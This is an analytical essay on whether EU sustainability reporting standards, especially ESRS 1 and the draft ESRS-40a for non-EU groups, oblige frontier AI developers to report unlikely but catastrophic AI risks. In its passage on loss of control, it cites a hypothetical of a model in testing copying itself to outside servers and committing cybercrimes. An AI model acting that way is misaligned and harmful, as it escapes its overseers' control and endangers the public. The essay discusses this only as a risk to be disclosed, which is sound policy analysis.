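# Should companies have to disclose low-probability catastrophic AI risks under impact materiality?

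## Materiality and catastrophic AI risk

Companies publish sustainability reports, usually once a year alongside their accounts, to describe their effects on people and the environment and how social and environmental change affects them. Many large companies in the European Union must do this by law. Others do it by choice or because their own governments have introduced similar rules. A carmaker with a hundred thousand workers and several thousand suppliers has some effect on almost everyone it deals with, and a complete account of those effects would be too long for anyone to read. Reporting standards therefore include a test, which accountants call materiality, for whether something matters enough to go into the report.

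Most impacts that count as material are familiar, such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries or water use. Companies that build advanced AI systems may also be able to cause harm that is very unlikely in any given year but large enough to kill a great many people. It is unclear whether such harm counts as material.

EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the EU's reporting standards, requires companies to omit information that is not material, apart from some supplementary information. This is because long reports with needless detail can obscure the parts that matter, as Partnership on AI explains in *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide for companies. So a company that judges an AI catastrophe immaterial should normally leave it out of an EU report.

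### Two tests of what matters

People who write reporting standards disagree about whom a report is for, and the disagreement has produced two tests.

Financial materiality is the test of whether a matter could affect the company's finances and so investors' decisions. Under ESRS 1, a matter passes if it has, or could reasonably be expected to have, a material influence on, for example, the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Impact materiality is the test of whether the company's actual or potential effects on people or the environment are significant. These include effects that reach people through the company's products and business relationships, so a manufacturer cannot exclude a harm merely because a customer or supplier caused it. Under the EU's double materiality rule, a company must report a matter if it passes either test.

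Suppose a factory pours waste into a river, killing fish downstream and sickening people who drink the water. No law forbids the discharge, the people downstream cannot afford to sue, and the factory's customers live far away and never hear about it. The factory loses nothing and saves the cost of treating its waste. An investor valuing the shares can ignore the river, so the pollution fails the financial test, but it clearly passes the impact test. Under double materiality the factory has to report it, and under ESRS 1 impacts can be material "exclusively from an impact perspective".

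The example holds only while the pollution costs the factory nothing. If the government imposes a fine or a large buyer leaves, the pollution becomes financially material too. GRI (2021), whose standards many companies use to report their impacts, expects most if not all impacts to become financially material eventually. If that were right, investor reporting would catch up with impact reporting in time. The expectation is reasonable for harm that builds up over years, because people downstream can organise and a legislature can act while the factory is still running. It is much less reasonable for a single catastrophe, because the company may have no cost to report before the event and may not exist afterwards. GRI's case does not depend on the expectation, since companies using its standards may not give a material topic lower priority on the grounds that it lacks financial importance.

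In everyday speech a "risk" is a danger to anybody, but in ESRS 1 the word covers only sustainability-related dangers to the company's own finances. A danger to other people is called a "potential negative impact". Catastrophic AI risk, as most people use the phrase, is therefore mainly an impact in the EU's terms. A developer could truthfully report that AI misuse poses no material risk to it and still have a material impact to disclose. Only severity counts for a harm that has already happened, such as a polluted river, but for a potential harm the company must also consider likelihood, which causes most of the difficulty with AI.

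### The standard setters

In the EU, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) determines which companies must report, and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), the first of which is ESRS 1, set out what they report. EFRAG, an advisory body, drafts the standards. The EU adopted a revised version on 3 July 2026, which applies from the 2027 financial year, according to Partnership on AI. The reports are intended for investors and lenders, as well as business partners, trade unions and civil society groups.

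The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes standards based on impact materiality alone. Companies using them report their most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, whether or not those impacts affect profits.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) sets disclosure standards for investors, using financial materiality as the test. It was created in 2021 by the IFRS Foundation, the organisation behind the accounting rules that more than 140 jurisdictions require. Each jurisdiction decides whether to make the ISSB's standards compulsory, according to the foundation's *ISSB Frequently Asked Questions*. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1*, which explains the board's first standard, describes investor disclosures as a complement to reporting on impacts, not a replacement for it. The polluting factory would thus have something to report under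 the ESRS and GRI's standards, but under the ISSB's only once the river pollution began to threaten the factory's own prospects.

### Catastrophic AI risk and its routes

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Definitions vary widely. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) counts any rare and sudden accident costing more than $100 million, so a single plane crash can qualify. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil includes harm up to and including human extinction. AI safety laws have their own definitions. The definition used here sets a much higher threshold than Trout's and covers Weil's worst case. The most relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

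People who worry about such harm usually describe two routes to it, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, somebody uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computers that run a power grid or a hospital system. In loss of control, a system that can act by itself does something its operators never intended and cannot stop in time. Trout gives a small-scale example of loss of control, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because the developer has not sold the model to anyone, the harm comes from the company's own operations, whereas misuse normally passes through a customer or user.

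The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is disputed, and some people who work on these systems would reject the term "low-probability." Low probability is best treated here as an assumption, because a harm this large would pass the impact test with little argument if it were likely. The hard case for a reporting rule is tail risk, a very unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

### Why the cost falls outside the firm

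A frontier developer that contributed to a catastrophe might not survive it, but its own loss would be a small part of the total. Economists call the harm to everyone else an externality. Weil explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that externalities are harms to people outside any economic transaction.

When a product injures its own buyers, the market puts some pressure on the seller to make it safer, because buyers who can see the danger will pay less or go elsewhere. Trout argues on this ground that liability matters more where the victims are third parties, who have no purchase to withhold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that proposals to make AI developers liable, such as California's bill SB 1047, centre on cases where a customer misuses a model and somebody else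 gets hurt. A person who dies in an epidemic that a stranger engineered with a chatbot's help may never have been a customer or shareholder of the chatbot's maker. Some large accidents would harm customers, as in Trout's example of an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a client's core platform and brings down systems everywhere. Even then, most of the people affected would probably be the client's users rather than the developer's.

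Lawsuits could in principle make the developer pay for the harm it causes, but two things limit these payments. The first is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they put in. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, give the example of a person who pays $100 for stock and so risks only $100, however much harm the company does. The second is that the company itself may run out of money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties, including firms, that cannot pay in full for the harm they are liable for. Such parties have less at stake than the courts assume, and so less reason to take care.

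Trout applied this to the AI industry using a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many of the start-ups could not. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay depended on investors' willingness to put in more money. The analysis used finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. The largest start-ups have grown so much since then that some of these results may have changed.

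The larger trouble is that $20 billion is a small number for this purpose. Value a life at $10 million, a round figure in the region of those that US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, and 2,000 deaths already come to $20 billion. A million deaths come to $10 trillion. Now suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths:

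- expected harm to other people: $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion a year
- expected loss to the company and its owners: $20 billion ÷ 10,000 = $2 million a year

Under ESRS 1, the financial materiality test combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its effect on the company. For the company's owners, that effect stops growing once the company has lost everything. If an accident that killed one million people would already wipe out the company, one that killed ten million would cost its owners no more. The impact test has no such limit, which is the main reason to consider impact materiality for catastrophic risks.

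Lawyers have argued for decades about whether limited liability does real damage. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes the orthodox position, in which everyone accepts that the rule encourages excessive risk-taking and most consider this a necessary drawback of raising capital efficiently. *Against Limited Liability* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that this tradeoff is no longer worthwhile and that the people who control a firm should answer for its harms. Schley calls this a phantom problem and asks where the uncompensated victims are. That is a fair challenge for ordinary accidents, though Trout points to studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of firms taking less care when they could not pay. But a lack of victims is not evidence either way about a kind of event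 that has never happened.

Trout raises a more troublesome objection, which is surprising from someone who works for an AI insurance company. After reviewing the finances, Trout concluded that inability to pay is not the main thing distorting developers' incentives. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident, because the race for market share and the founders' own optimism influence them more. That seems a plausible account of how much care developers take, but the victims' losses would still be missing from the company's books, whatever motivates the people in charge.

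Changes in the law could bring some of those losses under the financial test by giving investors a reason to care about them. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that the scheme fails for any danger that is unlikely to cause such an accident first.

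### The question

Suppose a company trains or sells an AI system that has a small chance of causing mass death or helping someone cause it, but the company's own expected loss is too small to interest investors. Does a reporting rule based on impact materiality require the company to disclose this risk and what it is doing about it, and should it?

The first half is descriptive, and one can answer it by working out how the standards apply. None of the three sets has a standard devoted to AI, as Partnership on AI notes, so the answer depends on general tests written for every industry. The second half is normative. It would stay open even if the first were settled, because an existing duty may be a bad one, and a gap in the rules may be there for good reason. ESRS 1 does not require a company to change anything except its reporting, so a developer could disclose a one-in-a-million chance of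 disaster, do nothing about it and still comply in full. Any case for the duty therefore has to rest on what readers of the report could do with the information.

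## Which AI companies would have to report, and under what topic

EU law selects companies for sustainability reporting by size and does not single out AI developers. A company based in the EU comes under the CSRD if it has more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. These thresholds date from the Omnibus I Directive, a 2026 law that narrowed the CSRD.

Most frontier developers are headquartered outside the EU, so the more important rule for them is Article 40a of the Accounting Directive, the EU law on company accounts that the CSRD amended. Article 40a covers groups whose ultimate parent is in a non-EU country. EFRAG's *Exposure Draft ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026) contains the standard these groups would use, ESRS-40a.

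| | EU companies | Non-EU groups |
|---|---|---|
| Size test | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than €450 million EU turnover in each of the last two years, and an EU subsidiary or branch above €200 million |
| Standard | ESRS | ESRS-40a, or the full ESRS by choice |
| Materiality | Double | Impact only |
| First financial year | 2027, for companies not already reporting | 2028 |

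Estimates of how many groups this covers differ. *EU consults on sustainability reporting for non-EU companies* (2026), from the English accountancy body ICAEW, gives EFRAG's estimate as 630 to 870, with the largest numbers in the US, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. *EU CSRD* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Linklaters, also cites EFRAG but gives a figure of around 1,200. EFRAG plans to recheck the list of companies for a cost-benefit study, according to its *Conducting a CBA of ESRS-40a* (2026).

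### Which developers probably qualify

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would almost certainly have to report, whether or not they trained AI models, because each sells many billions of euros' worth of advertising, software or goods in Europe every year.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably pass the turnover test. €450 million is roughly half a billion dollars, so a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion needs only about 5% of it to come from the EU. With the $2 billion in revenue that Trout used for Anthropic, about a quarter would have been enough.

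The €200 million test is harder to judge from outside because it depends on which company in the group books the sales. If a US parent bills its European customers directly, its local subsidiary may have little turnover of its own. The meaning of turnover "generated in the EU" is also unclear, and Linklaters reports that the definition was still under review in July. If a German hospital buys access to an American model through a third company's cloud service, it isn't obvious how much of that sale counts as the developer's turnover.

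It is even harder to tell whether some other developers would have to report. Mistral is French, so it would have to report only if it exceeded both the employee limit and the turnover limit for EU companies. AI developers can earn a lot with few staff, so a company could easily exceed the turnover limit but be exempt because it has too few employees. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes models that anyone can download and run for free. A company like that may earn almost nothing in the EU however many Europeans use its models.

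Turnover is a reasonable guide to how much a company could pollute or how many workers it could mistreat, but a poor guide to whether its model could help somebody make a weapon. A small developer can release a very capable model before it has many customers, so any duty that relies on the present limits will miss some of the companies whose models pose this risk.

### Who has to publish

Article 40a requires the EU subsidiary or branch to publish the report, even though it covers the whole group. The subsidiary must ask its parent for the information. If the parent does not supply it, EFRAG's draft requires the subsidiary to publish what it has and state clearly that information is missing. Conventus Law's *Beyond Borders* concludes that compliance will in practice require coordination across the group.

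That effort is especially important for catastrophic AI risk. Research teams at the parent company are likely to hold the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and staff at a sales office in Dublin may never see them. A parent that didn't want to disclose the results could leave its subsidiary to publish a thin report with a note about the gaps. The note would at least be public, and it might embarrass a large company.

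Some subsidiaries may have to report earlier. A European subsidiary of Google or Microsoft that exceeds 1,000 employees and €450 million of turnover must itself report under the CSRD, even if the group files an ESRS-40a report. According to Linklaters, the group can obtain an exemption for such subsidiaries by applying the full ESRS to itself.

### What ESRS-40a requires

ESRS-40a keeps the structure of the ESRS but drops the financial half of double materiality, so a group reports only its material impacts and how it manages them. It keeps some financial information where readers need it to understand an impact.

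This makes ESRS-40a the clearest case in EU law of a reporting duty that does not depend on cost to the company. Many groups will already have assessed their financial risks for investors, and EFRAG allows them to reuse that work when they look for impacts. They must also consider impacts that they do not expect to affect their finances. The hypothetical developer in the previous section has such an impact. Whether it is material depends on how the developer weighs severity against likelihood.

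The standard is still a draft. EFRAG's consultation closed on 31 October 2026. EFRAG plans to send its advice to the European Commission in January 2027 (EFRAG, 2026), and the Commission will run its own consultation before adopting the standard. Groups would publish their first reports in 2029, covering 2028.

### The mixed approach

By default, a group reports on its impacts worldwide. Under an option in the draft called the mixed approach, a group still reports on climate worldwide but may limit other topics to its "EU-related impacts". These are impacts from products and services sold in the EU, including by distributors and other third parties, and from the group's activities in the EU. The group can apply the option to all or part of a topic, and must explain how it decided what to include.

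According to Jones Day's *CSRD for Non-EU Groups*, the Commission asked for the option, and EFRAG would not have proposed it on its own. The proposal drew a dissent in EFRAG's technical expert group, and its board approved the draft with reservations and four abstentions.

EFRAG's *Public Consultation Questionnaire* (2026) lists the board members' and experts' main concerns. EU companies have to report worldwide, so the option could put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Reports could also leave out relevant information and become harder to compare. Accountancy Europe, which represents the accountancy profession, called the mixed approach "artificial, burdensome" in a letter that ICAEW quotes.

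There is a decent case for the option. Supporters within EFRAG see it as a practical way to make Article 40a work, as Linklaters notes, and many companies had pressed for it. An American retailer could fairly object to EU law making it report on the wages of shop workers in Ohio, but that objection is much weaker when the harm crosses borders.

Suppose a US developer sells access to the same model worldwide, and a customer in Brazil uses it to engineer a virus that spreads to Europe. The definition of EU-related impacts covers harm that arises from a product sold in the EU, wherever the victims live, and one can read that condition broadly or narrowly.

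On the broad reading, the product is the model itself. The developer sells that model in both Paris and São Paulo, so the Brazilian customer's misuse counts. EFRAG's explanation that value chain impacts count "wherever they arise" gives this reading some support. On the narrow reading, the product is each customer's access to the model, so only misuse of access sold in the EU counts. The report would then not have to cover the epidemic, even if most of the people it killed were European.

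The narrow reading seems more natural for physical goods, since a car sold in Brazil is not a car sold in France. For a catastrophe it has an odd effect. Take the earlier invented figure of a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths. Suppose also that a fifth of the customers are in the EU and that all customers are equally likely to misuse the model:

- worldwide: a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths
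- EU-related only: a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a million deaths

If the product caused many small, separate injuries, leaving out non-EU customers would remove about four-fifths of the injuries. For an epidemic, leaving them out reduces the likelihood by four-fifths but doesn't change the possible death toll. A company that gives likelihood much weight could therefore judge the risk material worldwide but immaterial for its EU report.

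The option could exclude even more of the danger from loss of control. In Trout's example, the model escapes during testing. If the tests take place in California, then the developer has not sold the product in the EU and the accident does not come from its EU activities. One could argue that testing is part of making a product for later sale in Europe, but that would be hard to defend for a model the developer never meant to release.

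A developer may not be able to use the option, because the draft allows it only where a group can meaningfully identify its EU-related impacts. Relevant factors include having a separate business segment for the EU market, designing products specifically for that market and managing EU-related impacts separately. A developer with one model and one safety team worldwide would struggle to show any of these. Jones Day reads the condition as excluding impacts "of general global application".

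However, EFRAG says in its questionnaire that the draft lets companies use the option "without considering whether the impacts can be geographically contained", and asks whether respondents agree. The condition seems to concern how a company organises its business much more than how far a harm spreads. A developer with a separately managed European division could therefore have a good claim to the option, even though an epidemic would not stay within that division's market.

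EFRAG also asked whether companies should have to report human rights impacts worldwide. Requiring this would probably bring most catastrophic AI risk back into scope, because mass death is plainly a human rights impact. The simplest fix would be to withhold the option for any harm that cannot be contained within a region. The draft already does this for climate, partly because of the nature of greenhouse gas emissions, and the same reasoning applies to a pandemic.

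### Finding a topic for the risk

An in-scope developer still has to decide where in the report the risk belongs. The ESRS and ESRS-40a have the same ten topical standards, ranging from climate change and pollution to business conduct. Two of them cover people whom a company's products might harm.

The standard on consumers and end-users covers personal safety, including health and security. It fits a case in which a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, but it fits an engineered epidemic poorly because most of the victims would never have used the product.

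The standard on affected communities is a closer fit. EFRAG counts communities affected by a company's operations or value chain, which could include people harmed by a customer. The listed sub-topics include "security-related impacts", but these appear beside land, housing, water and the rights of indigenous peoples, so the list seems to have been written with mines and plantations in mind. A company could stretch "community" to mean the population of a continent, but that would be an awkward reading.

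The better route is probably an entity-specific disclosure, which paragraph 11 of ESRS 1 requires when the standards do not cover a material matter or cover it in too little detail. A developer therefore cannot leave out a material impact on the grounds that the ESRS have no AI standard. Partnership on AI gives responsible AI as an example of a topic for entity-specific disclosure.

An entity-specific disclosure must cover governance, strategy, how the company manages the impact, and metrics and targets, so far as this information is material. EFRAG requires any metrics to be based on assumptions that are reasonable, supportable and verifiable. The company must also consider whether readers can compare its metrics with those of others in its sector. Comparison will be difficult without a common list of things to report. If one developer counted blocked requests for help with pathogens and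 another counted hours of external testing, a reader could learn very little from the two numbers about which company was safer.

The choice of topic also affects timing. Under EFRAG's draft, groups may omit the requirements on consumers and on affected communities for their first two years of reporting. A group whose first report covers 2028 could leave them out until its report on 2030, published in 2031. The draft does not list entity-specific disclosures among the requirements that groups may delay. A developer could therefore delay disclosure by two years by treating catastrophic misuse as a consumer safety matter, which is a good reason for the final standard to specify the topic.

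### When a customer's misuse counts

Under paragraph 39 of ESRS 1, a harm that a customer causes can still count as the developer's impact if it is "connected with" the developer's operations or value chain. The paragraph does not require a direct contract between the companies. ESRS-40a contains the same rule.

EFRAG gives two examples. In one, a company's products contain cobalt mined by children, and the harm is connected with the company through a chain of suppliers, a smelter and a trader. In the other, a company lends money to a business that contaminates the surrounding land and water, and the harm is connected with the lender even though the business breached environmental standards that the two had agreed.

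The loan is the more useful comparison for AI. The lender provided something useful, and it remained connected to the impact even though the borrower broke the agreed conditions. By the same reasoning, a developer could not exclude a chemical attack merely because its terms of use prohibit making weapons, or because the attacker used the model through another company's app.

The comparison is imperfect because a bank normally knows its borrower and what the loan is for, whereas a developer may have millions of customers it knows little about. Somebody who downloads a free model may have no dealings with the developer at all, though the model is still the developer's product. The connection is less certain when a model is stolen, and neither of EFRAG's examples resembles a theft. A thief is not a business relationship in any ordinary sense, so the connection would have to be through the company's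 own operations, for instance because poor security let the thief in.

Paragraph 39 also sets no minimum for how much a product must contribute. The connection is obvious if a model guides a novice through each step of making a nerve agent, but if the attacker only used it to correct the spelling in some emails, the developer is about as connected with the attack as the electricity company is. A sensible rule would be based on how much harder the attack would have been without the model, but the developer has to make that judgement itself.

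Even where misuse counts as an impact, the developer may have little to report about preventing it, because ESRS 1 requires information about policies and actions in the value chain only to the extent that the company's own policies and actions extend there. A developer that monitors its customers for signs of weapons work would describe the monitoring. Without any monitoring to describe, a developer would still have to report the impact if it is material.

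### Guidance on AI disclosure

No group has yet reported under ESRS-40a, so there is no record of how developers would apply it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, wrote its July 2026 draft recommendations to help companies report on AI under existing standards. The recommendations are voluntary.

Partnership on AI suggests that companies explain who on the board oversees AI and whether the board sees the results of risk assessments. It also suggests that they describe high-risk uses of their systems, the share of revenue these uses bring in, and any limits on sales that go beyond what the law requires. It asks companies to consider disclosing how they identify misuse by customers and what level of danger leads them to alert the board or the public. The measures it suggests include incident reports and audit results, but it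 warns that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many impacts are hard to express in numbers.

These are sensible questions for a frontier developer, and honest answers would reveal something about how it handles extreme risks. But the draft never mentions catastrophe, mass casualties, biological or chemical weapons, or a system that escapes its operators' control. Its examples of high-risk uses include critical infrastructure and defence, along with hiring decisions, border control and mental health advice. It comes closest when it mentions "unknown risks" and risks with incomplete information, but it lists these under risks to the company's own strategy and finances, not under impacts on other people.

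The omission is understandable in guidance meant for every industry, since a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications has no reason to discuss engineered viruses. But it is a serious gap for frontier developers, because a company could work through every prompt in the draft and write a long, accurate chapter on AI without considering whether its models might help kill large numbers of people.

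Partnership on AI rates ESRS sustainability statements as a primary source for investors, regulators and civil society groups, but of limited use to safety researchers. For those researchers, it gives its top rating to model and system cards, which describe how an AI system works, how well it performs and where it fails. A developer that wants its sustainability report to inform people outside the field would therefore need to explain the technical evidence in those cards, not just link to them.

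## How severity is weighed against likelihood, and where the threshold sits

Once a developer has found a topic for catastrophic AI risk, it has to use the test in ESRS 1 to decide whether the risk is material. The test is hard to apply to an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes its operators, because the developer must decide how far a very low likelihood can count against a very large number of deaths.

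The revised test is now law. The EU published it on 21 September 2026 as Delegated Regulation 2026/1563, according to *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/1563* (2026), an entry in the Norwegian EU law guide Europalov. *Revised ESRS become law*, a notice from XBRL, the non-profit behind a data format for company reports, gave 10 November as the date it would enter into force. The first compulsory reports under it will appear in 2028, according to *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars.

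### The test in ESRS 1

Under paragraph 40, a company judges an actual harm by its severity alone. If somebody poisoned a reservoir last year with a model's help, the developer could not leave the attack out on the grounds that such attacks are rare. For a potential harm, the company considers "a combination of severity and likelihood". EFRAG does not specify how to combine them.

Severity has three parts. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how widespread it is (for people, the number affected), and irremediable character is how far the victims or the environment can be restored to their earlier state. Any one of these can make a harm severe. A single death can qualify because it is irreversible, and so can a milder injury that affects a million people. A company does not have to analyse each part separately if it can already see that the harm is severe.

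Mass death is as severe as possible on all three counts, so a developer could hardly dispute the severity of an AI catastrophe and would have to argue about its likelihood instead.

A company can count some safeguards when it estimates likelihood. Suppose a developer believes that its model, without safeguards, would have a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and that a filter on dangerous requests reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000. Under paragraph 43, the developer may use the lower figure only if the filter is already running and the developer can reasonably assume that it works. The developer may not count a filter it intends to install next year, or a policy that needs further action before it has any effect.

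Under the same paragraph, companies assessing materiality have to allow for the fact that readers may want to know about an impact however well the company manages it. People who live near a nuclear power station would probably want to read about its safety systems even if those systems made a meltdown extremely unlikely. Similarly, an AI developer can't assume that good safeguards remove the need to report.

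Companies must assess positive impacts separately and cannot offset them against negative ones. A developer that expects its models to save millions of lives through medical research would still have to assess the danger they pose without counting that benefit.

### The human rights exception

Under an exception at the end of paragraph 40, the severity of a potential human rights impact "takes precedence over its likelihood". ESRS 1 does not define "takes precedence", so the best guide to its meaning is where the rule came from.

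The rule for weighing severity against likelihood comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding by themselves, but they became the main international standard for how companies should treat human rights. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) explains that an ordinary risk assessment considers both an event's consequences and its probability, but that for human rights, severity is "the predominant factor". When a possible harm is very grave but unlikely, its low probability "does not offset" its gravity.

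The United Nations also rejected a simple comparison between what prevention costs the company and what the harm might cost it. A developer following this guidance could not justify skipping a safeguard on the grounds that its own expected losses from a catastrophe are small.

GRI adopted the same rule in GRI 3, its standard on choosing material topics. Companies judge a potential harm by its severity and likelihood, and severity takes precedence when the harm is to human rights. *IG1*, EFRAG's non-binding guidance on the 2023 ESRS, treats the impact assessment as the same under the ESRS and the GRI standards.

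The rule has a different effect in a reporting standard than in the Guiding Principles. Under the principles, a company should address all its human rights impacts, starting with the most severe. The official commentary, reproduced in *Guiding Principle 24* on Global NAPs, a site that tracks governments' human rights plans, adds that severity is relative to the company's other impacts. A company might reach an unlikely disaster later than it should, but the disaster would stay on its list. A sustainability report has a cut-off, and harms below it are left out.

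The texts suggest that precedence affects what companies report, not only the order in which they act. The United Nations' statement about offsetting comes from its answer on how to assess impacts, and EFRAG applied the precedence rule to "identifying material matters". A company should therefore not place a very grave human rights impact below the cut-off solely because it is unlikely.

### Whether mass death from AI is a human rights impact

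The exception matters only if an AI catastrophe counts as a human rights impact. The argument that it does starts from the United Nations' definition, under which an adverse impact occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to life, and a person who dies in an engineered epidemic can no longer enjoy that right or any other. The definition does not require the company to have intended the harm, or the victim to have been its customer.

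The United Nations also expected companies to reassess their risks when products "start to be used for unintended purposes", which fits the case of someone using a chatbot to make a weapon. It mentioned companies accused of complicity for supplying chemicals that others used to commit genocide. Those allegations depended on what the supplier knew, a stricter test than the one for reporting, but they show that a customer's harmful act can be a human rights matter for the supplier.

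There are two respectable arguments on the other side. The first is that human rights law mainly binds governments, and treaties generally place no direct legal duties on companies. The second is that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against being "arbitrarily" deprived of life, which does not obviously cover an accident that nobody wanted or foresaw. The second argument is strongest for loss of control, where there may be no human attacker, because the gross abuses that the United Nations lists, such as genocide, slavery and torture, are all things that people do to one another.

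The other argument is that the exception would become too broad. If every death is a human rights impact, so is every fatal car crash, and perhaps every serious injury. The ordinary rule, under which companies combine severity with likelihood, would then apply mainly to environmental impacts and to very few grave harms to people. EFRAG presumably wrote a separate rule for human rights because it expected some harms to people to fall outside that rule.

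The argument about governments is the weaker of the two, because the Guiding Principles exist to deal with companies that harm people's rights without breaking a treaty. The argument about breadth is more serious, but human rights bodies have already accepted much of that breadth. In 2022 the International Labour Organization added a safe and healthy working environment to its list of fundamental rights at work, which covers many ordinary accidents. It would also be strange to count one child's labour in a cobalt mine as a human rights impact but not a million deaths.

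Mass death through misuse therefore very probably qualifies, and mass death through loss of control probably does. A developer could still make a case that either is a product safety matter, and that classification could decide whether the risk appears in its report.

### How companies set the threshold

ESRS 1 sets no numerical threshold. Companies must support their decisions with "appropriate qualitative considerations and quantitative thresholds", and EFRAG leaves them to set the thresholds for their own circumstances. They do not have to use numbers if a description of the harm is enough to reach a reasonable conclusion.

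Many companies score each impact from 1 to 5 on both severity and likelihood, multiply the two scores, and report anything above a cut-off. Others place the impacts on a grid of severity against likelihood and colour the squares that count as material.

EFRAG's guidance includes an example grid that plots severity against likelihood. The company in the example marks the square for the highest severity and lowest likelihood as material because the environmental consequences would be catastrophic. This is useful for AI because the human rights exception does not apply to environmental harm, so the example shows that a company can also report a very unlikely catastrophe under the ordinary rule. But EFRAG presents the choice as the company's own judgement, and accepts that impacts with very low probability "may or may not be material".

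So two developers could have the same model and evidence, colour that square differently, and both comply. Under the 2023 standards, companies had to disclose their thresholds, so a careful reader could at least find out why one had reported the risk and the other had not.

People whom a harm might affect are supposed to have some influence on the result. If a company already talks to them as part of its checks on human rights and environmental harm, EFRAG calls those discussions "a key input". A mining company can consult three nearby villages, but an epidemic could affect almost anybody, so an AI developer would have to rely on civil society groups, which EFRAG accepts as stand-ins. These groups may well rate the danger higher than the developer does, but the developer still makes the decision.

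### What changed in 2026

The revised standards give companies more freedom to leave topics out without a detailed assessment. Under the "top-down" approach in paragraph 27, a company can decide whether a topic is material by looking at its business model, sector, locations and value chain. It has to assess particular impacts only where the answer isn't evident, or where a closer look could reasonably be expected to change the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), which contains the revised standards, explains that this approach helps companies avoid unnecessary work.

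For most companies, it seems reasonable to rule out clearly immaterial topics without scoring them, as a bakery might do with its impact on coral reefs. But a frontier AI developer's sustainability team might treat the company as an ordinary software business, with electricity use and employee welfare as its obvious topics. The team could then exclude catastrophic misuse before anyone has considered how severe or likely it is.

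A developer that pays its own researchers to test whether models can help with biological weapons would find it difficult to defend judging that danger too obviously immaterial to assess. A company can also carry over last year's conclusions only if there has been no significant change, and a much more capable model would surely count as one.

Under paragraph 32, companies also do not have to assess every possible impact, and should concentrate on areas where material impacts are "deemed likely to arise". This phrase makes more sense as a reference to the parts of the business where a material impact is likely to be found. For a company that trains frontier models, the models are the natural place to look. Reading the phrase as permission to ignore anything unlikely would contradict the test for potential harms, which allows a grave but unlikely impact to be material.

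The revision also changed the rule for harms that fail the test. The 2023 standards allowed companies to omit some immaterial information. EFRAG advised the European Commission to write that companies were "not required" to disclose such information, but the Commission banned them from disclosing it, according to IBR-IRE's *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG* (2026), a comparison from the Belgian institute of company auditors. The Commission wanted to stop companies from reporting unnecessary information, including information they add because they think their auditors expect it.

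Before the change, a developer that was unsure about a catastrophic risk could include a cautious paragraph and let readers judge it. Now the developer has to decide whether the risk is material. If it decides the risk is immaterial, it can mention it only as clearly marked supplementary information. This makes the company's choice of threshold more important, and IBR-IRE expects companies to need better records of why they left something out.

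### Two harms and one cut-off

A hypothetical company could cause two harms. Harm A is an AI catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, as in the earlier examples. Harm B is a fault in its warehouse robots with a 50% chance each year of seriously injuring ten people. The company multiplies each harm's severity score by its likelihood score and reports any harm for which the result is at least 10.

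| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Result if it happens | 1,000,000 deaths | 10 serious injuries |
| Severity score | 5 | 3 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |
| Severity × likelihood | 5 | 12 |
| Reported? | No | Yes |
| Expected toll each year | 100 deaths | 5 injuries |

The company reports the risk from the robots but omits the risk of catastrophe, although the catastrophe's expected toll is 20 times as high even if a death counts as no worse than an injury.

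Part of the problem is that the scales don't distinguish between risks beyond their end points. If a company gives the top severity score of 5 to any accident that kills more than ten people, an explosion that kills twelve gets the same score as an epidemic that kills a million. Likewise, if a likelihood score of 1 covers everything below 1% a year, a harm with a 1 in 200 chance gets the same score as one with a 1 in 200 million chance.

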